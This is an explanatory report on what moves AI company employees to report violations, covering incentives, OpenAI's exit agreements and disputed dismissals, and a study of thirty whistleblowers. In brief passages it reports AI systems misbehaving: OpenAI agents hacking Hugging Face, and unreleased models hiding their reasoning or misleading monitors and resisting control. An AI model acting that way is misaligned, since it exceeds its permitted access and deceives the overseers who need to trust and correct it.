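# What could move AI company employees to report violations

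## Why AI insiders are asked to report, and what the decision involves

A whistleblower is someone who learns of wrongdoing through their work and reports it to a person or body able to act on it. In the AI industry, potential whistleblowers are insiders, meaning current and former employees and contractors of the companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and of the firms that supply those companies with chips and data centres. The violations they might report are breaches of a law, an international agreement on AI, or a safety commitment that binds the company. Such rules are hard to enforce if no insider reports a breach, and researchers have proposed a range of incentives to make insiders more willing to report.

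Governments would depend on insiders because they can see so little of AI development from outside. Companies develop models in private data centres, and trade secrecy can cover the code, the training data and the results of internal tests. Katyal's 2018 law article, *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, cited this secrecy in proposing whistleblowing as a possible remedy. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, add that often only the people who helped to create a model have the expertise to identify its risks. They imagine a company whose routine safety test shows that a new model can easily be persuaded to plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure to release the model, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. Outsiders would have no reason to suspect a problem.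 Audits, pre-release evaluations and incident reports could give governments more information, but when Bullock and Arnold wrote, in mid-2025, the United States had made few of them mandatory.

AI companies also have many insiders. The papers that describe GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini each name between 287 and 1,254 contributors, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND. A company that broke a rule on a large scale might therefore have to keep many people quiet. Experience in other industries suggests that this is difficult. Whistleblowers there expose 40% of fraud, compared with 16.5% for internal audits, according to *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026), a guide from the nonprofit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). However, a skipped safety test may leave much less evidence than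 fraud, which leaves a trail of payments that investigators can follow.

### Internal and external reporting

An insider can report internally (to a manager, a compliance office or the board) or externally (to a regulator, a member of Congress or a journalist, for example). The choice affects the insider's legal position. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act is a US bill that was still pending in November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). It would protect reports made within the company or to the appropriate government officials. Bullock and Arnold note that it would probably not protect an employee who went to the press or a watchdog group.

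In most of the AI and technology cases that AIWI has collected, people raised the concern internally first and reported it externally when that failed. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, found a similar shift among well-known whistleblowers from many industries. Half of their first reports went to an outside party, compared with at least 83% of their last reports.

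Beri and Baker define a whistleblower programme as a central office for an industry that receives, processes and investigates tips and offers incentives to the people who send them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) runs one for finance. Baker and colleagues sketch one for international agreements that would let an outside inspector hear from a developer's staff.

### The proposed incentives

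Baker and colleagues list the measures that might make staff more "morally, socially, or financially motivated" to report. They name trainings, certifications, knowledge tests, hiring practices, safety culture, financial rewards, and asylum or refugee status. A knowledge test normally belongs to a training course or a certificate, which leaves six kinds of incentive. The paper says little about how each would work, but the reasoning is not hard to supply:

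- **Training** teaches staff which acts break the rules, and where to take a report.
- **Certification** makes a qualification a condition of certain jobs, so that the holder has a professional standing to protect that does not come from the employer.
- **Hiring practices** bring in people who are more likely to object when they see a violation.
- **Safety culture** makes a report an ordinary part of the job in the eyes of colleagues and managers. Baker and colleagues suggest that industry and political leaders could help by publicly calling whistleblowing legitimate.
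- **Financial rewards** give the whistleblower money, usually a share of the sanction, which is the fine or other sum that the authorities collect from the violator.
- **Asylum or refugee status** gives a new home to an insider whose own government would punish the report.

Protection against retaliation, including anonymity, is a separate measure from the six incentives listed here. Baker and colleagues say they are unsure whether the incentives would be enough. A developer or a state might make a major effort to cultivate loyalty and to compartmentalise the work so that each person knows only their own part. Baker and colleagues do not claim that any of the six incentives would overcome such an effort.

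### The decision as an inequality

A simple inequality helps to sort out what each incentive can do. An insider who knows of a violation reports it when

A + M + P > R + S + L

| Term | What it stands for | Incentives that act on it |
|---|---|---|
| A: expected award | The size of the award times the chance of receiving it | Financial rewards |
| M: moral pull | How strongly the insider's values and professional identity call for a report | Training, certification, hiring practices |
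| P: value of protection | The part of the loss from retaliation that law, anonymity or refuge would spare the insider | Asylum; legal protection |
| R: expected loss from retaliation | The harm that an unprotected insider could expect: lost pay, a damaged career, lawsuits, threats | Safety culture, where it restrains managers |
| S: social cost | Lost standing among colleagues and friends | Safety culture |
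| L: pull of loyalty | The felt duty to the team and the company | Hiring practices, certification, safety culture |

Nobody makes this calculation with real numbers, and its terms have no common unit, but the financial terms can be roughly compared. Suppose a regulator pays 20% of a $10 million sanction and the insider puts the chance of success at one in ten. The expected award is $200,000. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data in which the median total pay of Anthropic engineers is about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. The expected award equals a little over four months of that pay. Beri and Baker therefore suggest that AI whistleblowers should receive more than the 10–30% of the sanction that the SEC pays, unless the sanctions are large enough to make up the difference.

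Pay is only one part of R. Ganz and Koch point out that a foreign employee who loses a job may also lose the right to stay in the country, and with it the practical ability to fight the dismissal in court. Bullock and Arnold observe that the threat of a lawsuit over a nondisclosure agreement can discourage employees from reporting even where the company would probably lose. Such fears have some basis, since 57–67% of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation.

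Protection can at most cancel this loss, although asylum is a partial exception because a residence permit may be worth having for its own sake. Even if P equals R, A + M must exceed S + L for the insider to report, and legal protection cannot preserve friendships with former colleagues. The social consequences can be severe, because people who took part in questionable conduct often denigrate those who speak out against it, according to studies reviewed by Dungan, Waytz and Young (2015). Beri and Baker expect these consequences to be severe in AI, where researchers at rival companies often know one another.

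Unlike fear of social consequences, loyalty would hold an insider back even if nobody ever found out who had reported. In five studies, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013), in *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, found that decisions to report varied with how much weight people gave to fairness relative to loyalty. This held both for lasting differences between people and for differences the experimenters induced, which suggests that an employer or a regulator could shift the balance too. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) add that the insider also chooses between loyalty to a narrow group, such as the company, and loyalty to a wider one. An engineer who feels loyal to a profession or to the public therefore has a reason to report. Certification makes most sense as an attempt to create that wider loyalty.

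The terms can also affect one another. An offer of money might raise A but lower M by weakening the moral motive to report, which economists call crowding out. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which financial rewards made reporting significantly more likely and did not substantially crowd out the motives that come from expecting other people's approval or disapproval. Beri and Baker, citing a later review, call the experimental evidence on crowding out conflicting. Laboratory experiments also cannot put participants' careers at stake.

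### Knowledge, a channel and trust in action

The inequality applies only to someone who knows of the violation, has a safe way to report it, and has some chance that the recipient will act. A generous award does not create any of these conditions, so they need separate treatment, even though people often call them incentives.

Employees can decide whether to report a violation only if they know about it. An engineer who has seen only the compliant part of a project has nothing to report for an award or to feel guilty about, and raising the award from 10% to 30% of the sanction does not change that. Suppose that each person who knows of a violation has a 1% chance of reporting it, and that they decide independently. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. If ten people know, it is just under 10%, and incentives would have to raise each person's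 chance from 1% to about 18% to bring it back to 87%. Colleagues do not really decide independently, but a report is still less likely when fewer people know. Compartmentalisation reduces the number who know, and a developer that picks its most loyal staff for the secret part also reduces the chance that any one of them will report. Baker and colleagues warn of such a case, in which a violation involves only a small, well-vetted and closely watched group.

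At least 90% of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. That fits the argument, but a sample of people who reported cannot show how many colleagues never found out. Partial knowledge may sometimes be enough. Baker and colleagues note that an employee who is unaware of any violation may still know facts that contradict what the company has told an inspector, and could spot the falsehood if the inspector showed them the company's declaration. Insiders also need to recognise a violation when they see one, and training can help with this. In the cyberattack example above, Bullock and Arnold think it is highly uncertain whether the company has broken any law.

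AI employees' access to their companies' work is changing. OpenAI long kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read about many projects unrelated to their own work, according to people interviewed for AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). OpenAI says it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories under strict access controls, and it has restricted access further. It has good reasons to do so. In October 2026, US authorities charged one of its engineers with planting a recording device in an executive conference room. But these restrictions also reduce the number of honest employees who could notice a violation.

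A safe channel carries a report to someone who can act on it, without exposing the sender. Microsoft's safety framework, as quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets employees raise concerns, anonymously if they choose, with protection from retaliation. OpenAI's channels run through its legal team, which would also have to defend the company. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised this as a conflict of interest. A written policy does not help much if staff have not read it or do not believe it. *Call on AI Companies* reports that many of the insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust their company's system. When AIWI asked AI companies to publish their policies, one replied with a cease-and-desist letter, according to the technology news site The Information.

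Trust in action is the belief that the recipient will do something about the report. Employees who lack it expect less benefit from reporting but face most of the same risks. If a regulator ignores a tip, it pays no award and the violation continues, which greatly weakens the moral case for reporting, but the employer may still retaliate and colleagues may still be angry. Ganz and Koch call the expectation of inaction the primary deterrent to whistleblowing. The best evidence for a similar claim comes from a 2010 survey of more than 40,000 US federal employees, published as the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011). Respondents said that whether their agency would act on a report mattered more than any fear of unpleasant consequences, and that saving lives mattered more than either punishment or reward.

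People are imperfect judges of what would move them to report. Chicago Booth's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* summarises later research in which participants expected organisational factors to matter much more than they appeared to, and misjudged the importance of loyalty and concern for others. The federal survey may therefore overstate the role of the agency's response. Its finding about saving lives seems more reliable, since concern for others was one of the factors associated with reporting. The AI industry has at least one clear case of lost trust. According to AsiaOne's sources, OpenAI employees raised security concerns with top executives and the board over several years, and some became convinced that management cared more about keeping up with competitors.

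### Why most of the evidence comes from other industries

AI companies have so far produced few cases to study. AIWI has published a collection of cases with six named whistleblowers and 16 anonymous reports, covering large technology companies as well as frontier AI developers. One of the named cases concerns self-driving cars. In 2026 AIWI was running a survey with Coventry University on what keeps staff at six AI developers from speaking up, and planned to publish a report on the results.

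Research on whistleblowing in general is also thin. *The incentives matrix*, a 2010 article by Feldman and Lobel that compared rewards, liabilities, duties and protections, said that individual reporting of illegal behaviour was largely understudied. Sixteen years later, Beri and Baker could name only one other paper devoted to whistleblower policy for AI. Their 30 cases come from 15 industries and end in 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

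Finance, nuclear power and arms control have longer records of insider reporting, but insiders in those fields could usually point to a settled rule, and in finance there was also a company that could pay a fine. Much of what worries AI staff is not yet illegal. If there is no fine, an award set as a share of it is worth nothing, and a government that secretly broke an international agreement on AI would be unlikely to pay a fine.

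## OpenAI from 2024 to 2026: what binds staff to a developer, and who spoke anyway

Since 2024, OpenAI employees have repeatedly objected in public to how the company handles safety, though few accused it of breaking a law. Their disputes are still useful evidence of what keeps AI staff quiet, because they revealed exit contracts, share schemes and a leak investigation that outsiders would not normally see.

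### The exit agreements of 2024

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbade them to criticise the company. They could not even acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares or share-like units they had already earned. Vox's reporter Kelsey Piper, whose summary Willison (2024) reproduced, thought this equity was likely to be worth millions of dollars.

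Equity often makes up most of technology workers' pay, according to Business Insider's *Documents leaked to Vox show OpenAI pressured departing employees over equity* (2024). The agreement therefore put at risk pay that people had already earned.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, refused to sign. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, he left in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do). *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts his equity at nearly $2 million. He estimated that this was at least 85% of his family's net worth. He was willing to give up the money just to keep the right to criticise OpenAI, even though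 he was not yet sure what he wanted to say and still had to keep the company's secrets under an agreement he had signed on joining.

OpenAI backed down within a week of the Vox report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. OpenAI also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024)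 reported that the release covered most past employees, so some may have remained bound.

Even if OpenAI never took anyone's equity, the threat gave every departing employee who believed it a reason to sign. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, attribute the company's retreat to media coverage and say the law offered Kokotajlo little protection.

In July 2024, the contracts also led one or more anonymous whistleblowers to ask the SEC to investigate whether OpenAI had illegally restricted its workers from speaking about the risks of AI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to waive their right to whistleblower awards, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers* reported. The SEC already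 had rules against such agreements, so the whistleblowers could point to a specific violation.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked AI companies for four commitments:

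1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and will not punish such criticism by interfering with vested economic benefits.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets and other intellectual property.
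4. It will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth demand went furthest, because it would have allowed staff to reveal confidential information to the public. The signatories accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but they wanted to remain free to go public until one was created.

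Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees. Five former employees signed by name (Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler). Four current and two former employees signed anonymously, although OpenAI had released most former employees from the non-disparagement clause less than two weeks earlier. The other two signatories were Ramana Kumar, who had left Google DeepMind, and Neel Nanda, who still worked there and was the only current employee of either company to sign by name. The group is small, but the anonymous signatures suggest that some people still feared speaking after OpenAI removed the threat to vested equity.

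OpenAI replied that staff could already raise concerns in regular question sessions with the board, in leaders' office hours and through an anonymous hotline, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* compared the letter with earlier disputes at Meta and Google. In those disputes, the company lost interest in a safety or ethics team, some of the team's members spoke out, and the company then eliminated the team in a reorganisation. OpenAI had disbanded its own team for long-term AI risks the month before the letter.

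### The disputed dismissals

OpenAI has dismissed safety staff in at least three disputed episodes. In April 2024 it fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, reportedly for leaking information. Aschenbrenner later said he had shared a memo about poor security with the board, and that the company reprimanded him for it and then looked for a reason to fire him. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* summarised this account and warned that it was only one side. OpenAI had not answered it after more than a week.

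In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the company said she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation.

The best-documented case concerns three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the risk of people losing control of AI. METR was investigating a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Wang had coined "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up.

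Balesni was trying to preserve a way to monitor AI models. Reasoning models write out many of their intermediate steps in text that people can read. Some AI company employees feared that newer designs would do more of their reasoning in a form people can't read. In August, Balesni and colleagues proposed that companies agree not to pursue designs that hide reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, had drafted a similar proposal. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his own version.

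On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Within weeks OpenAI opened a leak investigation. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, describes what followed. Security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The staff found that some of the three had used disappearing messages to talk to Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to separate meetings at the same hour and fired them. The news was public by 1 October, when Common Dreams published *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* (2026).

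OpenAI says the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company said that it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described, and that it does not fire anyone for raising concerns. It gave few details, saying it generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman said that the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

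All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say OpenAI never told them in writing what they had mishandled. Balesni says that in his exit call the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley.

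OpenAI told Wang that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had once needed the access for work and had asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and, by her account, reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem. Investigators had told Balesni that Greenblatt was the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to The Information.

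Outsiders cannot settle this dispute because OpenAI has kept the necessary evidence private. The company had a legitimate reason to look for a leak, since the design of its models is among its most valuable secrets. But the explanations it gave the three were weak and differed from person to person, so Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, thought they were probably pretexts. Neither account shows that the three had reported a violation, but both suggest that private contact with an outside safety researcher counted against at least two of them.

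Even if OpenAI had good grounds, its silence about them could discourage other employees, who cannot tell which conduct led to the dismissals. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or raise safety concerns. His claim is hard to check, because people who are afraid to speak are unlikely to confirm it publicly.

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to pull back from METR. In a letter to the company's board and safety committees, they urged OpenAI to keep working with outside safety groups and to preserve the ability to monitor its models. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations. Later in October, it announced that it had run a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said, however, that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings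 it could share.

### Where OpenAI's own policy draws the line

OpenAI published a revised Raising Concerns Policy in January 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). The policy prohibits retaliation against anyone who raises a concern in good faith. Employees may go to an outside authority without telling the company first. OpenAI's examples include the SEC, Congress, law enforcement and the California attorney general's hotline. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the policy the most comprehensive from any frontier AI company but doubted that staff could enforce it.

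METR and Redwood do not appear among these examples, and neither is a government body. The policy's list of misconduct includes unauthorised disclosure to third parties, leaks to the media and the use of unapproved communication channels. OpenAI's policy protects an engineer who reports concerns about a model to the California attorney general. If she instead sends the same information to a nonprofit over Signal without permission, OpenAI may treat it as misconduct, even though the nonprofit might well understand the problem better.

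Staff can report misconduct to several teams, including Global Security Investigations, which also questioned the three researchers about the leak. Employees who want to avoid that team can use an anonymous "Integrity Line". Concerns about AI safety go through a separate process, in which the compliance team consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders or a board committee. OpenAI says this process is not a formal investigation.

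OpenAI (2026) said in a note accompanying the policy that current and former staff still may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects. The policy therefore falls short of the fourth "Right to Warn" demand. According to an appendix, European law may protect disclosure to the media or civil society in limited circumstances, for example when an authority has failed to act in time.

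### Open dissent, leaks and reports to an authority

OpenAI's staff have continued to speak, but mostly in ways other than reporting a violation. In open dissent, employees criticise a company publicly, usually under their own names and without revealing secrets. In a leak, they give inside information to a journalist. In a report, they inform an authority that can investigate and impose a penalty.

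Resignation has been a common form of open dissent. When Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for long-term risks, left in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left by that August. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reports that more researchers publicly quit OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a widely shared warning that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity. People who resign can speak more freely and may still report what they saw, but they lose access to the company's systems and will not see violations that begin after they leave.

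The largest act of dissent was the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, in which more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. A company can dismiss one critic much more easily than several hundred. Signing may also have carried little social risk, since so many colleagues did it, and the chief executives of both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the idea of pacing in September. The letter shows that many employees will support a cautious policy in public, but it is much weaker evidence of whether one of them would report a colleague's violation alone. Wang signed the letter, but no public evidence connects her signature to her dismissal.

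Other employees have gone to the press. In the autumn of 2026, five people told reporters about years of internal warnings over OpenAI's security, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. On 24 November, the news site Axios published a report based on more than two dozen sources, described in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* and Farrell's *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (2026). Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI said that some unreleased models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. They also said that the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to control during tests. Some insiders wanted new training to stop, while others thought the companies could bring the models under control.

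OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that keeping a model internal did not make it safe.

The Axios report appeared less than two months after OpenAI dismissed the three researchers, so the dismissals did not silence everyone. But the researcher whom Axios quoted on the danger of models that can trick their makers spoke anonymously. An anonymous source can alert the public and put pressure on a company, as leaks did in the equity dispute. A regulator would find it harder to act on such a source, because it could not easily question the person or ask for documents. Representative Greg Casar of Texas responded to the report by saying that Americans deserved to hear from these employees directly.

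The July 2024 complaint to the SEC remains the clearest example of OpenAI insiders reporting a violation to an authority. There may have been others, since confidential reports can stay secret for years, while open letters and leaks are public. But the shortage of rules on AI itself probably also helps explain why fewer reports to authorities are known than open letters and leaks, since the SEC complaint concerned contracts.

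### What binds staff, and what the company controls

OpenAI's record shows several forces that can keep an employee quiet. The company controls some of them directly and can only influence others.

| Force | How it discourages speaking | How far the company controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Unvested equity | An employee who leaves or loses the job normally forfeits shares not yet earned | Almost fully: it sets the terms and can end the employment |
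| Vested equity | Savings stay tied to the company after the employee has earned them | Largely, while staff need the company's help to sell |
| Contracts | Staff fear a lawsuit or a financial penalty | Largely: it writes the terms, within legal limits |
| Fear of dismissal | One unexplained firing can frighten many colleagues | Largely: it decides whom to fire and what to explain |
| Small job market | A critic may fear that the few rival developers will not hire them | Slightly: rivals make their own decisions |
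| Belief in the mission | Staff may think that exposing the company would help a less careful rival | Partly, through hiring and leadership |
| Friendship | A report may harm colleagues or end relationships | Slightly |

OpenAI promised in 2024 not to cancel vested equity, but staff may still need the company's cooperation to sell it. In December 2024 the investor SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock from eligible holders, who could each sell as much as $10 million. If holders offered too many shares, current employees would have priority over former ones, according to Fortune (2024). This gave employees a reason to stay, even though those who had left kept their equity. In July 2026 a former OpenAI researcher named Ho told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he worried about what would happen to it.

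These sums are large compared with most plausible awards. Suppose, as earlier, that a regulator pays 20% of the sanction and the insider sees a one-in-ten chance of success. The sanction would then have to be $100 million to match the $2 million that Kokotajlo risked, and $500 million to match a $10 million share sale. An insider who expected to keep the vested shares would need less, but could still lose salary and unvested equity.

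A stock market listing would weaken the company's control over vested equity, because holders could eventually sell without its help. Anthropic's shares were already trading in November 2026, and OpenAI was planning its own listing. But a listing would not release unvested shares, and it could make colleagues more hostile to anyone who reported a violation, because their own savings would lose value on the day the news came out.

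The small job market can also help employees. Developers compete for a limited number of skilled researchers, and Wiblin argues that they fear losing talent if their own staff see them as the villains. This fear gives a large group of employees considerable influence, but probably gives less to one person whom several companies regard as a security risk.

Belief in the mission can either keep people quiet or lead them to speak. Leike urged OpenAI to become a "safety-first AGI company" as he left. Kokotajlo quit because he no longer trusted it to act responsibly. Both seem to have cared about OpenAI's stated mission and to have stopped believing that its leaders would achieve it safely. A company that recruits people with a promise of safety may therefore hire some who later criticize it publicly.

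Loyalty to the company was clearest in November 2023, when OpenAI's board tried to remove Altman. About 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him. They may have signed out of friendship, belief in the mission or concern about the value of their equity, and it is unclear from the letter which mattered most. Transformer noted that Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Leike all appeared not to have signed, although Leike called on the board to resign. So few names were missing that managers could easily have worked out who had not signed. A developer that wanted a loyal team for secret work could use the same information to decide whom to leave out.

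## Thirty known whistleblowers: what moved them and what held them back

OpenAI's record contains few known reports to an authority, so the cases Beri and Baker collected from other industries are a better guide to what moves people to report. They wrote their March 2026 study for officials who might set up an AI whistleblower office.

The 30 cases are a random sample from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one kept by the Government Accountability Project, a US organisation that works with whistleblowers, and the other by Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020, and 73% took place in the United States. For each case, Beri read interviews and press reports, usually for 90 minutes to three hours, and then filled in 58 fields about the whistleblower, the organisation, the wrongdoing and the report.

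The typical whistleblower was about 45, well educated and successful in a large organisation. Roughly 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing, and between 20% and 33% had taken part in it.

### Motives and deterrents

Whistleblowers have a reason to present their motives as noble, so Beri compared accounts from different people and considered the incentives of colleagues who had stayed silent. He marked a motive as unclear where the evidence was too thin, which is why the results are given as ranges. For example, fear of retaliation was a factor for 13 of the 30 whistleblowers, was not a factor for five, and was unclear for the other 12. The share affected is therefore between 43% (13 of 30, counting none of the unclear cases) and 83% (25 of 30, counting all of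 them).

| Factor | Yes | No | Unclear | Possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motive: moral concern | 26 | 0 | 4 | 87–100% |
| Motive: grudge | 10 | 11 | 9 | 33–63% |
| Motive: money | 8 | 22 | 0 | 27% |
| Motive: protection or anonymity | 8 | 19 | 3 | 27–37% |
| Motive: higher social standing | 1 | 19 | 10 | 3–37% |
| Deterrent: social cost | 14 | 7 | 9 | 47–77% |
| Deterrent: retaliation | 13 | 5 | 12 | 43–83% |
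| Deterrent: doubt that anyone would act | 12 | 5 | 13 | 40–83% |
| Deterrent: legal consequences | 5 | 12 | 13 | 17–60% |
| Deterrent: harm to the organisation | 2 | 25 | 3 | 7–17% |

The ranges account only for missing information, and the small sample adds more uncertainty. For the share of whistleblowers with a moral motive (26 of 30), a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 70% to 95%.

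Motives often overlapped. Of the 30 people, 26 had a moral motive and ten had a grudge, so at least six had both. A whistleblower's report may therefore be sincere and accurate even if the employer is right to call them disgruntled.

Of the sample, 57–67% suffered retaliation, most often harassment (27–37%) or unjust dismissal (20–30%). Four people, three of them at private companies, received death threats. Reporting damaged the careers of 43–57% and made little or no difference to 23–40%. It helped the remaining 17–30%, including Erin Brockovich, who received $2.5 million from the settlement of her case against a gas and electricity company and went on to campaign for clean water.

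### The people missing from the sample

All 30 people reported successfully and became known for it. The sample leaves out colleagues who knew of the same wrongdoing and kept quiet, as well as people who gave up after nobody listened. This makes it hard to tell what effect the motives had. If 87% of the silent colleagues also thought the wrongdoing was immoral, moral views would not help to predict who would report it.

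The figures for deterrents have the same weakness, because the sample leaves out anyone who was deterred from reporting. Only two of the 30 hesitated because a report might harm their organisation, but that doesn't show that loyalty to an employer rarely keeps people quiet.

Beri and Baker acknowledge this problem and partly address it. Many whistleblowers made several failed reports before one succeeded, so the dataset compares the first and last steps of each case. Beri also gathered what he could about colleagues who chose not to report, and used it when judging motives. Beri and Baker also point out that some of their results match studies that did not select famous cases.

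The reply helps only a little, because failed reports by people who eventually succeeded reveal little about those who stopped trying. The information on silent colleagues was too sparse to publish as separate fields, so readers cannot systematically compare them with the whistleblowers. Beri also built the dataset himself, and the paper does not mention a second researcher who judged the motives independently.

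Selecting famous cases probably distorts some figures more than others. Only four of the 30 whistleblowers sought anonymity, which Beri and Baker attribute partly to the lists they chose, since stories with a named person attract more attention. Two of those four, Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner, later lost their anonymity.

### Why so few whistleblowers reported for money

Money was a motive in only eight of the 30 cases, but few of the whistleblowers could have expected any. Only four used a legal process that might have paid them. Three sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that lets a private person sue a company for defrauding the government and keep part of what the government recovers. The fourth filed a claim for retaliation. Most of the others reported to people who could not offer a reward, so the low figure is weak evidence of how many would respond to an offer. For this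 reason, Beri and Baker recommend financial awards despite their own finding.

A better test would be to study people who all had a chance of a reward. For *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010) interviewed 26 of the 42 whistleblowers they identified in 17 False Claims Act cases that pharmaceutical companies settled between 2001 and 2009. The law entitled the whistleblowers to 15–25% of the money recovered.

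All 26 said the reward had not motivated them to join the lawsuit. Eleven cited their own integrity, seven cited public safety or concern for others, and seven cited bringing wrongdoers to justice. Five wanted to protect themselves from being blamed if the fraud came out. A law that made AI engineers personally liable for hiding a violation could give them a similar reason to report.

Only six of the 26 had set out to bring this kind of lawsuit. The rest came to it after consulting a lawyer about something else, such as unfair treatment at work, or because family or friends encouraged them. This makes it more believable that most of them were not first motivated by money, though the reward may still have influenced their later decision to sue or the advice they received.

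Gibson Dunn (2011), a law firm that defends companies in such cases, doubted the denials. It pointed to Ven-a-Care, a small Florida company that had reported several drug makers and received $155.6 million from settlements in December 2010. One business that brought repeated claims is weak evidence about employees, but the firm's doubt is reasonable. The interviewed whistleblowers had received a median of $3 million after fees and taxes, and people who received that much may not want to admit that the money mattered. Kesselheim and colleagues also warn that some interviewees may have given socially desirable answers.

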